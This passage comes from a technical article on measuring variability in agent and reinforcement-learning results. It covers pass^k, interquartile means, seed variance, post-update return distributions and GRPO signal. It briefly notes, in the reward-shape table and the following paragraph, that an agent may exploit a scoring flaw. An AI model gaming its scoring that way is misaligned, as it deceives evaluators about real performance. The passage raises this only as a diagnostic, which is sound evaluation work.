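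The averages also hid losses on individual tasks. The observed success rate rose on 291 of the 507 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Some of these changes are noise, but on 164 tasks an approximate 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero. If the intervals were accurate, chance alone would produce only about 25 such results. In bank support, which had the largest average gain, the rate fell on 28 of 104 tasks.

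### Does pass^k penalise harmless variation?

Because pass^k counts only outcomes, it does not penalize agents for solving the same task in different ways. The agents in Mehta's experiment took between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions on average in ten runs of the same question, and this variety lowers pass^k only where some of the answers are wrong. Measuring the similarity of actions, which Rabanser and colleagues include in consistency, is more likely to discourage reasonable variety. They suggest leaving it out for open-ended creative work, while auditors may need an agent to follow the same steps each time.

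Varied actions can also be a sign that a model is likely to be wrong. In the same experiment, models were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they used at most two action sequences, and 41–65% of the time where they used four or more. Hard questions explain part of this gap because they produce both errors and variety. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the association weakened for three models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

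The objection is stronger when the grading is unreliable. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct results at random, an agent that is always right has a mean of 0.95 but a pass^5 of 0.77 and a pass^8 of 0.66. Pass^k can also be low when nearly identical results fall on either side of a pass mark. Evaluators therefore need to check the grader before they interpret a low pass^k. Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because of errors in the answer key.

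Whether inconsistent success matters also depends on how people use the agent. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can discard a bad one and ask again, so pass@k may be the relevant measure if reviewing takes little effort. In customer service without human review, each failure affects someone, and pass^k is the chance that $k$ customers with the same request all get the right result. The chance of completing $k$ different tasks in a row is instead $\mu^k$ if the tasks are independent random draws, which is 3.1% for five tasks with either the specialist or the erratic agent. The mean is the right measure of expected success for someone who needs each task done only once.

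Which agent scores higher can depend on $k$. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each task has a pass^3 of 0.73 and a pass^4 of 0.66. A specialist that always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest has 0.70 for both, so it ranks second at $k=3$ and first at $k=4$. Outcome consistency implicitly uses $k=2$, because it equals $1 - 4(\text{pass}^1 - \text{pass}^2)$.

An evaluator can instead publish the whole curve, or choose $k$ to match the number of times the agent will repeat a task before anyone checks it. The curve also shows how reliability varies across tasks. Mehta cites a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o's pass^k fell from 60% at $k=1$ to 25% at $k=8$. If GPT-4o had a 60% chance of success on every task, its score would have fallen to 1.7%, so it must have been highly reliable on some tasks and poor on others. Milletarì and Kundu recommend publishing the mean, pass@k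 and pass^k together, since none can replace the others.

Repeated errors matter whether performance is measured by pass^k or pass@k. In the question-answering experiment, for 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, the runs followed at most two different sequences of actions and the majority answer was wrong. Taking a majority vote among three runs raised accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87–88% for three of the four models, but they then answered only 54–62% of the questions.

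### Benchmarks with unlike scales

Success or failure has the same scale on every task, but one video game may award tens of points and another hundreds of thousands. Researchers therefore usually rescale the returns on each Atari game so that a random player scores 0 and an average human scores 1. In a game where humans do only slightly better than random play, a modest number of extra points becomes a large normalised score.

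Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that a single game can greatly raise the mean score on a widely used set of 55 games. Two algorithms, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, scored above 50 on James Bond, where human-level play scores 1. That game alone adds at least 0.9 to each algorithm's mean, as much as human-level play on 50 other games would. The median has the opposite weakness. If an algorithm does well on 28 of the 55 games, its scores on the other 27 could all drop to zero without changing the median.

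As an alternative, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean. It pools the scores from all games and training runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. They also propose the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1. Four invented algorithms, each with one run on eight games, show how the measures differ:

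| Normalised scores | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on one game, 0.5 on seven | 6.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 1.2 on five games, 0 on three | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 on all eight games | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 on six games, 0 on two | 0.68 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

The interquartile mean removes the effect of the score of 50, but it can't distinguish the algorithm that does fairly well everywhere from one that fails completely on a quarter of the games. Like the median absolute deviation, it is insensitive to outliers, even when they are failures. The optimality gap includes the failures but not how far scores exceed the target. On the real games, Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of the algorithms depended on the measure. Recent algorithms typically had better medians and interquartile means, but seemed to do worse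 on games where they were below human level.

The main advantage of the interquartile mean over the median is that it needs fewer runs to detect an improvement, because it uses the sizes of half of the scores and not just the middle one or two. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these runs. Reliable comparisons of medians needed about 50 to 100 runs, whereas most published studies had used three or five. The interquartile mean detected the same improvements with far fewer runs. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For one algorithm, its expected value differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, which is over a third of the algorithm's 0.08 lead over a rival.

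A performance profile avoids choosing a single summary. For $M$ games and $N$ runs per game, with scores $x_{m,n}$, it plots

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau],$$

the share of scores above each threshold $\tau$. As with the curve for a single policy's returns, the area under it is the mean if no score is negative. The curve falls to one half at the median of the pooled scores. An extreme score can move the curve by at most $1/MN$ at any threshold. Profiles also show where two algorithms change places. The algorithm IQN had a larger share of scores than its rival Rainbow above thresholds of 2 and higher, and a smaller share above lower ones.

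The profile keeps every score but drops the game and run it came from. If agents can only pass or fail, the specialist and the erratic agent have identical profiles, because half of the outcomes are 1 for both. The interquartile mean doesn't distinguish them either. With outcomes of 0 and 1, it equals $2(\mu - 0.25)$ when the mean $\mu$ is between 0.25 and 0.75, so it depends only on the mean. For example, the pass rate of 0.725 in *AgentLens* would become 0.95.

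Plotting each task's average over its attempts does separate the two agents. Agarwal and colleagues advise against this kind of profile for games because it is biased when there are few runs and usually more variable. The bias also affects pass-or-fail tasks. The erratic agent has a 0.5 chance of success on every task, but with five attempts per task, it would succeed every time or never on about 6% of the tasks, and its averages on the others would range from 0.2 to 0.8. The unbiased formulas for pass^k and pass@k correct for this noise on average, so they are better suited to small numbers of attempts.

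## Averaging over training runs and policy updates

Engineers who run the same training program twice usually get two different policies. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a robot simulator, reports PPO training runs on a simulated hovering task. Five runs with the same random seed had learning curves that coincided. Five runs with different seeds had widely scattered curves, although the code, hyperparameters, hardware and the simulator's seed stayed the same. A user who trains once gets only one of these results.

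### How a seed changes the policy

A seed has more influence in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning because the agent produces its own data instead of learning from a fixed set of labelled examples. If its first random actions lead to a reward, the next update makes those actions more likely, and the agent collects more data near that reward. A copy that misses the reward learns from other situations. Clary and colleagues note that poor initial weights or unlucky early actions can lead an agent to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, so that it never earns a high reward.

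Most studies change one global seed and observe the combined effect. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead examines sources of randomness one at a time. Fixing all of them lets other researchers repeat a result exactly, but it doesn't make the result typical of the algorithm.

Results can vary even more between implementations of one algorithm than between seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) tested three published implementations of TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, on the simulated runner HalfCheetah. With networks of the same size and five runs each, their mean returns were 1,939, 834 and 205.

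In that paper's best-known experiment, Henderson and colleagues ran a single implementation of TRPO ten times with different seeds, split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the two mean learning curves was statistically significant (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016), even though only the seeds differed. Some of the 126 possible splits will produce very different averages by chance, so the experiment doesn't show how often a random split misleads. But it does show that five-run averages can mislead, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

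### What a mean over runs hides

Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN on Mountain Car, the task with the underpowered car, for 100,000 steps each. The mean final return was about −425. Most runs ended near −450, and a smaller group ended near −250. If every run lay exactly at one of these two values, the better group would make up one eighth of the runs, because

$$\tfrac{7}{8}\times(-450) + \tfrac{1}{8}\times(-250) = -425 .$$

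The mean of −425 is therefore a poor forecast whether someone trains one agent or keeps the best of ten. A single run will probably give a slightly worse result, while ten runs have about a 74% chance of producing at least one agent from the better group.

Mean learning curves can also show a pattern of learning that no agent follows. Suppose each run scores 0 until it discovers the solution and then scores 100, and the discovery is equally likely at any point in 100,000 steps. The mean curve rises in a straight line and passes 40 at step 40,000, but no run scores 40. In a set of 50 DQN runs on Mountain Car, Patterson and colleagues found that the mean curve matched no individual agent's curve, and that the run with the median score had a much more jagged curve than the mean.

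A small study can miss a group of bad runs. On PuddleWorld, another simple test task, about 5% of DQN runs fail, so ten runs have a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) of including no failure. When that happens, the estimated mean is too high and the observed spread is too small, which makes the confidence interval too narrow. Patterson and colleagues calculated several intervals from one set of ten successful runs, and four of them missed the mean they had estimated from 250 runs.

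For this example, they found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate intervals and 30 for an accurate mean. But a researcher using that many runs could easily miss the failures. At a failure rate of 5%, 20 runs include no failure 36% of the time, and 30 runs include none 21% of the time. A researcher would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Patterson and colleagues found that DQN had rare but severe failures on nearly every task they tried. On Lunar Lander, some agents flew away from the landing site and lost points until the time limit. On Cliff World, a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. The interquartile mean would drop these failures no matter how many runs the researchers collected, so they consider it more useful for combining scores from many tasks than for summarising runs on one.

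### One hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured variation between runs on a much larger scale. They trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, for a total of 11,800 runs. PPO runs lasted 10 million steps and SAC runs lasted 1 million. A run's score was its average return over all training episodes, so it reflects both how fast the agent learned and how good it became.

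Some of the distributions were roughly bell-shaped, some were lopsided and some were bimodal. A Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether data are compatible with a normal distribution, rejected normality in about 68% of cases. Some of those distributions may still have been close to normal, since a test on 100 runs can detect modest departures. The practical effect of a departure from normality depends on the distribution's shape.

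The effect was severe for PPO on pendulum-swingup, in which the agent has to swing a pendulum upright. About 30% of the runs failed, with scores around zero, and all of these failures lay outside the band of one standard deviation around the mean. A simplified case explains how this can happen. If a share $p$ of runs scores 0 and the rest score $h$, the lower edge of the band is

$$\text{mean} - \text{standard deviation} = h\Big[(1-p) - \sqrt{p(1-p)}\Big],$$

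which is above zero whenever $p$ is less than one half. So if all the successful runs have the same score, the band always omits a minority of runs that score zero. At $p = 0.3$ it extends from $0.24h$ to $1.16h$. It therefore leaves out every failure and includes scores higher than any run achieved. Policy B, which returns 100 in 70% of episodes and 0 in the rest, has the same problem within a single policy.

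As an alternative, Tanaka and Mahmood propose the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, divided by the range of possible scores on the task:

$$\text{IPR-90} = \frac{U^{(95)} - U^{(5)}}{M - m} .$$

Here $U^{(x)}$ is the $x$-th percentile of the run scores, and $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest possible scores. On pendulum-swingup, where 30% of runs fail, the 5th percentile is the score of a failed run, so the measure includes the failures. In the comparison experiments with supervised learning, the measure never exceeded 5%.

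The simplicity of IPR-90 has a cost when there are few runs. A tolerance interval also aims to cover the central 90% of runs, but it widens to allow for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. For $n$ runs with continuous scores, the range from the lowest to the highest contains at least a share $\beta$ of all possible runs with probability

$$1 - n\beta^{\,n-1} + (n-1)\beta^{\,n}.$$

For $\beta = 0.9$, this probability is 8% with five runs and 26% with ten, and reaching 95% takes 46 runs. Tanaka and Mahmood argue that tolerance intervals are harder to interpret and that percentiles remain useful even with five runs, because they accurately describe the observed spread. But the observed spread of five runs almost always understates the true range, and IPR-90 does not indicate this.

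Failures rarer than 5% also have no effect on IPR-90. If 4% of runs collapsed and the other 96% had identical scores, the true IPR-90 would be zero. At a failure rate of 5%, roughly that of DQN on PuddleWorld, the failures would affect IPR-90 in some samples of 100 runs and not in others. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that the choice of 90% has no theoretical basis. On 11 of the 59 tasks, they had to use the lowest and highest returns from their own experiments as the limits of the scale, so adding one unusually good or bad algorithm would change the values for all the others.

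An algorithm that fails in every run also has a narrow range. When Tanaka and Mahmood added two further algorithms, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the environment and use it to plan, they therefore calculated the average range only on tasks where all four algorithms could sometimes do reasonably well. That left 21 of 48 tasks. The table covers the last 100,000 steps of training, with all scores as percentages of the highest possible return:

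| Algorithm | Training steps | Mean, 48 tasks | 5th percentile, 48 tasks | IPR-90, 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29.9 | 21.1 | 33.4 |
| SAC | 1 million | 32.5 | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 48.1 | 41.6 | 10.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 48.7 | 38.7 | 17.5 |

TD-MPC2 has the slightly higher mean, but TD-MPC has a better 5th percentile and a narrower range, so someone who can do only one training run might prefer TD-MPC. In the table, IPR-90 for PPO and SAC was also larger at the end of training (33.4 and 25.3) than over the whole of it (29.3 and 19.9), so the differences between runs don't come only from some agents learning later than others.

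A comparison of means can be reliable even when runs vary widely. Tanaka and Mahmood also ran DQN and Rainbow, a later algorithm that builds on it, 100 times on each of five Atari games. Both varied considerably, with IPR-90 averaging 17.4% for DQN and 14.3% for Rainbow over the whole of training. But the 5th percentile of Rainbow's scores averaged 48.8%, far above the 95th percentile of DQN's at 28.4%. Nearly every Rainbow run scored higher than nearly every DQN run, so Rainbow ranked higher on the mean, the median and both tails.

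### Training runs of language models

Researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning typically start every run from the same pretrained model, which removes the effect of random initial weights and may explain why some of their results vary much less. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which repeats its training runs for programming models with three seeds, reports a standard deviation in success rate of at most about 0.5 percentage points for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion. The averages could still hide a difference in behaviour. Two versions of the larger model, trained with different selections of test cases, had success rates of 61.7% and 61.6%, but the one trained with the stricter selection exceeded resource limits more often with every seed.

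Results varied more between runs in other experiments. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) describes a method that improves a small model's answers by adjusting an image in its input. Three runs on the ToolMind test reached accuracies between 68.4% and 83.2%. All three started from the same image, and the seed changed only the order of the prompts and the random answers during training. On four other tests, the method's standard deviation was between 1.7 and 3.1 points, so the algorithm and the model alone don't determine how much the seed matters.

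Variation between runs can also be larger than the effect researchers want to measure. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward functions with three runs each. With a reward for accuracy, the measured effect (the dependence gap) was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. With a reward for faithful reasoning, it was +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The second reward has the higher mean (0.084 compared with 0.029), but a researcher who ran each version once could have found a large advantage for either.

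*SD-Search* (2026) used five seeds per method and got a clearer result. Its new method, which trains a model to search for information, averaged 0.428 on question-answering tests, compared with 0.404 for an earlier reinforcement learning method. Both had a standard deviation of 0.008, and the new method had the higher average with every seed. Five runs can be enough to detect a difference three times the standard deviation. They are much less useful for detecting rare failures, since a failure with a 10% chance of occurring in each run has a 59% chance of not appearing in any of the five.

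### Variation within a training run

A mean curve that levels off at 90 out of 100 can have at least two causes. One run in ten may never learn anything, or every run may learn the task but drop to zero at one in ten checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training). In the first case, an engineer has to discard the failed runs. In the second, the engineer can use any run, provided they test several checkpoints before choosing one.

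*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes separate measures for variation between training runs, between policy updates, and between episodes of a finished policy. It measures dispersion, or overall spread, by the interquartile range, and risk by conditional value at risk (CVaR).

| Source of variation | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
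| Time within a run | Interquartile range of the changes between successive evaluations | CVaR of these changes, and CVaR of the drawdown |
| Training runs | Interquartile range across runs, after smoothing each curve | CVaR of the final scores |
| Episodes of a finished policy | Interquartile range across episodes | CVaR across episodes |

Stability measures use changes between evaluations because raw scores would make steady improvement look like instability. The drawdown is how far the current score is below the best score so far. An agent that gradually forgets what it has learned might score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. No single change is larger than 10 points, but the drawdown reaches 40. An agent that recovers from one bad checkpoint might score 90, 50, 90 and 90, in which case the largest drop and the largest drawdown are both 40.

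Chan and colleagues applied the measures to five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 runs per task. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, at similar levels, but SAC was more reliable on every measure of variation over time and between runs. After training, both ranked relatively poorly for consistency between episodes. On 60 Atari games, the algorithm Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

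These comparisons use average ranks across tasks, so they show which algorithm was more reliable but not by how much. The Atari data also contain only five runs per game, so the worst 20% is a single run. Chan and colleagues also use CVaR because the interquartile range ignores the tails, but CVaR captures failures only if there are enough runs to include them.

### The next update as a source of chance

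A single update can cause a large drop in return between checkpoints. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) studied this with policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, in simulated environments with no randomness and a fixed starting position. Every episode of such a policy therefore has the same return, but a tiny change to the network's weights can change that return drastically.

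Learning algorithms make such changes all the time. SAC and TD3, for example, draw a random batch of past experience and adjust the weights to improve the policy on that batch. Another batch would have led to slightly different weights. If $\theta$ stands for the current weights, $X$ for the random batch, $u$ for the update rule and $R$ for the return of a policy with given weights, the return after one update is

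$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = R\big(u(\theta, X)\big).$$

This is a random quantity because $X$ is random. Rahn and colleagues call its distribution the post-update return distribution. To estimate it, they took a saved policy, applied one update, ran the updated policy for 1,000 steps and recorded its return. They repeated this from the original weights with other batches until they had 1,000 alternative updates of the same policy. They did this for 600 policies from PPO, SAC and TD3, with 20 training runs per algorithm and ten checkpoints per run.

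To find policies that an update can easily ruin, they measured the left-tail probability, the chance that the return after an update is less than half of the most common return:

$$\text{LTP} = P\big(0 \le \mathcal{R} < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mode}(\mathcal{R})\big).$$

Suppose one policy returns 4,000 after every possible update, while another returns 4,400 after 90% of updates and 400 after the rest. Both have a mean of 4,000, but their left-tail probabilities are 0 and 10%. In the experiments, some policies had almost no lower tail, while others with similar mean returns lost more than half of their usual return after up to about 10% of updates.

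Two policies trained with SAC to control a simulated one-legged hopping robot had similar returns but different gaits. One moved upright and kept its return after nearly all of 10,000 updates. The other had a curved, less stable gait that was sometimes faster but failed after many more of the updates.

To examine how the failures happen, Rahn and colleagues then chose ten TD3 policies per task whose returns had a lower tail. For each policy, they compared a successful episode after one update with a failed episode after another. In nearly all pairs, the robots earned rewards at almost the same rate until one made a sudden misstep. The two-legged walker fell, which ended the episode. HalfCheetah, whose episodes don't end after a fall, got stuck in a position that earned little reward and only sometimes recovered. The bad updates therefore left most of the behaviour intact, and the low returns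 came from single mistakes with lasting consequences.

Rahn and colleagues also gradually changed the weights of one good policy into those of another from the same training run. The return hardly ever collapsed, even when more than 100,000 training steps separated the two policies. It collapsed far more often between policies from different runs, so averaging the weights of two good policies from separate runs can produce a useless one. Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run specialises in one family of behaviours, which fits the variation between seeds.

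Mean return alone is also not enough to infer how a policy responds to updates. In another test, new networks learned to imitate TD3 policies. On the two-legged walker, the mean returns of copies and originals correlated at 0.97, but their left-tail probabilities correlated at only 0.22. On HalfCheetah, both correlations were about 0.98 or higher.

The post-update distribution matters most to someone who will continue training or who has to choose a checkpoint. It matters less if an engineer freezes the policy, because the other possible updates will never happen. Rahn and colleagues suggest that policies with a long lower tail may also perform poorly when moved from simulation to a real robot, but they tested changes to the weights, not that transfer. Their evidence comes mainly from simulated walking and running. In a small test on four Atari games, returns also varied a great deal after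 single updates, but the distributions had different shapes, and the left-tail probability didn't always describe them well.

The size of the change matters too. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how far random changes can move a policy's weights before half of 64 altered copies lose the task. Policies from evolution strategies tolerated larger changes than PPO's under each definition of losing the task that the researchers used, but the ratio varied from 2.2 to 5.7.

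### Training for more stable policies

A policy that always fails has a left-tail probability of zero, because its return can't fall far below its usual level. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) sets a related target, which limits the probability that a perturbed policy's return falls more than $\epsilon$ below its mean. A consistently bad policy also meets this target, so a stability target has to be combined with a requirement on the return itself.

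Rahn and colleagues use CVaR for this purpose, since it is low both for policies with a bad tail and for policies that are bad throughout. Their method estimates the post-update distribution before and after each proposed update. It accepts the update only if

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\text{new}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\text{current}),$$

where $\delta$ is a small tolerance, and they had the best results with $\alpha = 0.1$. After 40 updates from the same starting policies, this method had reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3.

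Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, looked for a method that doesn't have to test so many alternative updates. They started from DPPO, a version of PPO that learns to predict the whole distribution of returns. To this they added a penalty for either the skewness of the predicted distribution or its kurtosis, which is high when extreme values account for much of the variance. They trained each method ten times on four simulated robots and measured the standard deviation of the returns after single updates:

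| Task | PPO | Rejecting updates by CVaR | DPPO | DPPO with kurtosis penalty | DPPO with skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |

With the kurtosis penalty, the spread on Walker2D fell by 75%, from 799 to 196, at a comparable return. On HalfCheetah it rose by 56%, from 265 to 413, and the method from Rahn and colleagues also increased it. Predicting the distribution without a penalty was not enough to reduce the spread, and on Walker2D it made the spread much larger than with ordinary PPO.

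Jabs and colleagues offer an explanation based on the critic, the part of PPO that predicts returns during training. The correlation between the critic's predictions after an update and the actual returns was 0.74 on HalfCheetah, 0.20 on Walker2D and about 0.5 on the other two robots. They argue that PPO is already stable where the critic's predictions follow the returns closely, so the penalty helps only where they don't. Four tasks, with only one exception, are too few to establish this. The penalty also acts on predicted variation from chance in the environment, while the table measures variation from the choice of update. There is not yet a theory of when reducing one will reduce the other.

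Each standard deviation in the table is an average over ten training runs. PPO's 799 on Walker2D could mean that all ten policies were fragile or that a few were extremely fragile and the rest were stable. The standard deviation also doesn't distinguish unusually good updates from bad ones, so a fall from 799 to 196 doesn't necessarily mean that failures became rarer by the same proportion.

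## What the shape of the rewards can reveal

A histogram of returns can help an engineer find out why an agent does badly, but different faults often produce the same shape. John Schulman, lead author on the TRPO and PPO papers, gave a talk on debugging in August 2017. According to *DeepRLHacks*, an attendee's notes on the talk, he told researchers to look at the minimum and maximum return as well as the mean, and at episode length. In a game that the agent always loses, the return may stay at its minimum while the episodes get longer, meaning the agent is at least losing more slowly.

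### Six shapes and their possible causes

| Shape | Possible causes | Checks that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Spike at the lowest reward | The agent never reaches the goal; the scoring program rejects correct results; one type of task or one training run fails completely | Score a known correct solution; compare episode lengths; split by task and by run |
| Spike at the highest reward | The agent has mastered the task; the task is too easy; the agent exploits a flaw in the scoring | Try harder tasks; read trajectories; measure the outcome in another way |
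| Two clusters | Easy and hard starting situations; good and bad training runs; a chance event that decides the episode | Split by situation and by run; rerun from the same start |
| Long lower tail | Rare hard situations; single mistakes with lasting consequences | Rerun the worst episodes; plot return against episode length; read trajectories |
| A few very high values | Lucky starting situations; a skill the agent rarely shows; a scoring error | Read those trajectories; rerun from the same start |
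| Wider spread, same mean | Gains in some situations and losses in others; training runs that drift apart; longer episodes | Compare the means per situation and per run before and after; compare episode lengths |

Episode length can help explain low returns, and checking it requires no new episodes. In Lunar Lander, a crash ends the episode early, while an agent that hovers without landing burns fuel until the time limit. In the ball room from the first section, though, every failure lasts 32 steps and returns 0, so an evaluator has to look at where the agent went to tell failures apart.

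If every return is at the minimum, the scoring program may be rejecting correct results. Scoring a known solution would show whether it is. If the program is working correctly, the agent may never be reaching a reward. Schulman suggested watching a policy that acts at random. Reinforcement learning can make the right behaviour more frequent if the policy occasionally produces it, but training will probably fail if it never does.

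An evaluator can test whether two clusters come from the situation or from chance by repeating failed episodes from the same starting conditions. Of the two delivery robots that each fail in 30% of episodes, one fails at random and the other fails whenever the floor is wet. If five failed episodes all fail again, the failures are almost certainly not random, since random failures would all recur with a probability of only $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. The rerun has to restore the wet floor as well as the robot's position. It also needs new random draws, because a simulator that repeats the old ones will reproduce every failure whatever its cause. Reruns of one policy can't detect clusters that come from different training runs, as on Space Invaders.

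Reruns of the worst episodes need a comparison group. The lowest 10 of 1,000 returns are partly due to bad luck, so most of those episodes will improve on a second attempt even if their starting situations are unusually hard. If the starting situations also contributed to the low returns, the second attempts will still tend to be worse than reruns of ten ordinary episodes.

Schulman treated the maximum return as a level that a policy can learn to reach more often. That makes sense if the agent's own actions produced the return. If the episode happened to begin next to the goal, more training won't make such returns common, and if the agent found a flaw in the scoring, more training may lead it to exploit that flaw more often.

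When the spread of returns widens, an agent may have improved on some tasks and forgotten others. Suppose its mean return is 50 in each of four rooms, and later 80 in two of them and 20 in the other two. The overall mean is still 50, but the standard deviation between rooms has risen from 0 to 30. Longer episodes can also widen the spread. When the only rewards are 0 and 1, the mean determines the spread of single outcomes, so an evaluator can detect offsetting gains and losses only in the success rates of individual tasks.

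Some patterns in the rewards are just noise. Schulman described a graph in which one of three algorithms seemed to do best on seven tasks, but all three were the same algorithm run with different random seeds.

### Groups that give no signal

In some training methods for language models, the spread of rewards directly affects how much the model can learn. With Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each prompt several times, and a checker typically gives each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training program then calculates an advantage for each attempt $i$,

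$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. The update makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one of eight attempts is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven have −0.38 each. If all eight have the same reward, none differs from the mean, so the group provides no reward-based signal.

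Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the update that follows from $k$ correct attempts out of $G$:

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average direction in which the network's weights would move to make the correct attempts more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the incorrect attempts. The multiplier $\sigma$ is 0.5 when four of eight attempts are correct, 0.33 when one is, and 0 when all or none are. Bay and Yearick call $\sigma$ the size of the update, but the size also depends on the length of $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$, which can differ from prompt to prompt.

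If the model has a chance $p$ of solving a prompt, its group of $G$ attempts gives no signal with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this is 0.8% at $p = 0.5$, 43% at 0.1 or 0.9, and 66% at 0.05 or 0.95. When the mean reward is 0.5, more than 99% of groups give a signal if the model resembles the erratic agent described earlier, and none do if it resembles the specialist. Pooled rewards don't distinguish the two, so an evaluator has to measure the variance within each group.

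Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with 64 recorded attempts at each by the model Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would give no signal. With groups of 64, 17% still would, mostly because the model solved 7.2% of the problems every time and never solved another 4.0%.

The cause of these uniform groups changes during training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) notes that attempts tend to fail together early in training and on very hard tasks, and to succeed together once the model has mastered a task. The mean reward can therefore rise while the training signal shrinks. *Where Groups Split* (2026) notes that many prompts stay solved or unsolved for a whole training run, and proposes choosing prompts that are likely to produce mixed groups. Another method, DAPO, discards uniform groups and draws replacements.

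There is limited evidence that more variance within groups speeds up learning. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, Bay and Yearick found that DAPO's rule improved the hardest quarter of prompts fastest, though it needed 3.5 times as many attempts. The simulation used a single adjustable number per prompt instead of a language model, so learning one prompt could not help with another.

*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports data from real training runs with groups of eight. Prompts on which the model improved slowly contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 3.13 for prompts it learned and 5.26 for easy ones. But 35 of the 156 slow prompts contributed at least as often as the average learned prompt, so a lack of mixed groups can't be the whole explanation. Dividing by $\sigma$ is also unlikely to have slowed learning on these prompts, since the factor $1/\sigma$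 was about 17% larger when slow prompts contributed than when easy ones did.

The comparison doesn't show that variance caused the faster learning. A prompt whose success rate rises from 10% to 90% passes through the middle range, where mixed groups are most common, so the extra variance may partly be a result of learning. A better test would change only the variance. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) comes closer to this with a sampling method that makes the attempts at a prompt more varied. The method reduced the number of uniform groups throughout training.

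Checker errors can also produce mixed groups. Suppose a model always solves a prompt, but the checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers at random. About a third of the model's groups of eight will then contain both rewards. When the checker rejects one of the eight answers, that answer has an advantage of −2.65, and the update makes it less likely even though it is correct. Regrading the same answers would reveal the error, whereas these groups would look useful if judged by variance.

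### Splitting a reward into its parts

Many reward functions add up several parts, which can offset each other. Suppose a delivery robot hurries in half of its episodes and goes slowly in the rest:

| Episode | Task reward | Collision penalty | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 100 | −30 | 70 |
| Slow | 80 | −10 | 70 |

Every return is 70, so the return distribution has no spread, although the task reward $T$ and the penalty $P$ each have a standard deviation of 10. Their variations cancel:

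$$\operatorname{Var}(T+P) = \operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(P) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(T,P) = 100 + 100 - 200 = 0 .$$

If the robot went slowly at the start of training and always hurried by the end, its learning curve would be flat while the collision penalty tripled. An engineer who saw only the total might conclude that the robot had learned nothing. Recording the task reward and the penalty separately for every episode would reveal the change and show that the two are high in the same episodes.

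Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, apply the same idea to an agent's predictions. Their agents learn a separate value for each type of reward,

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a),$$

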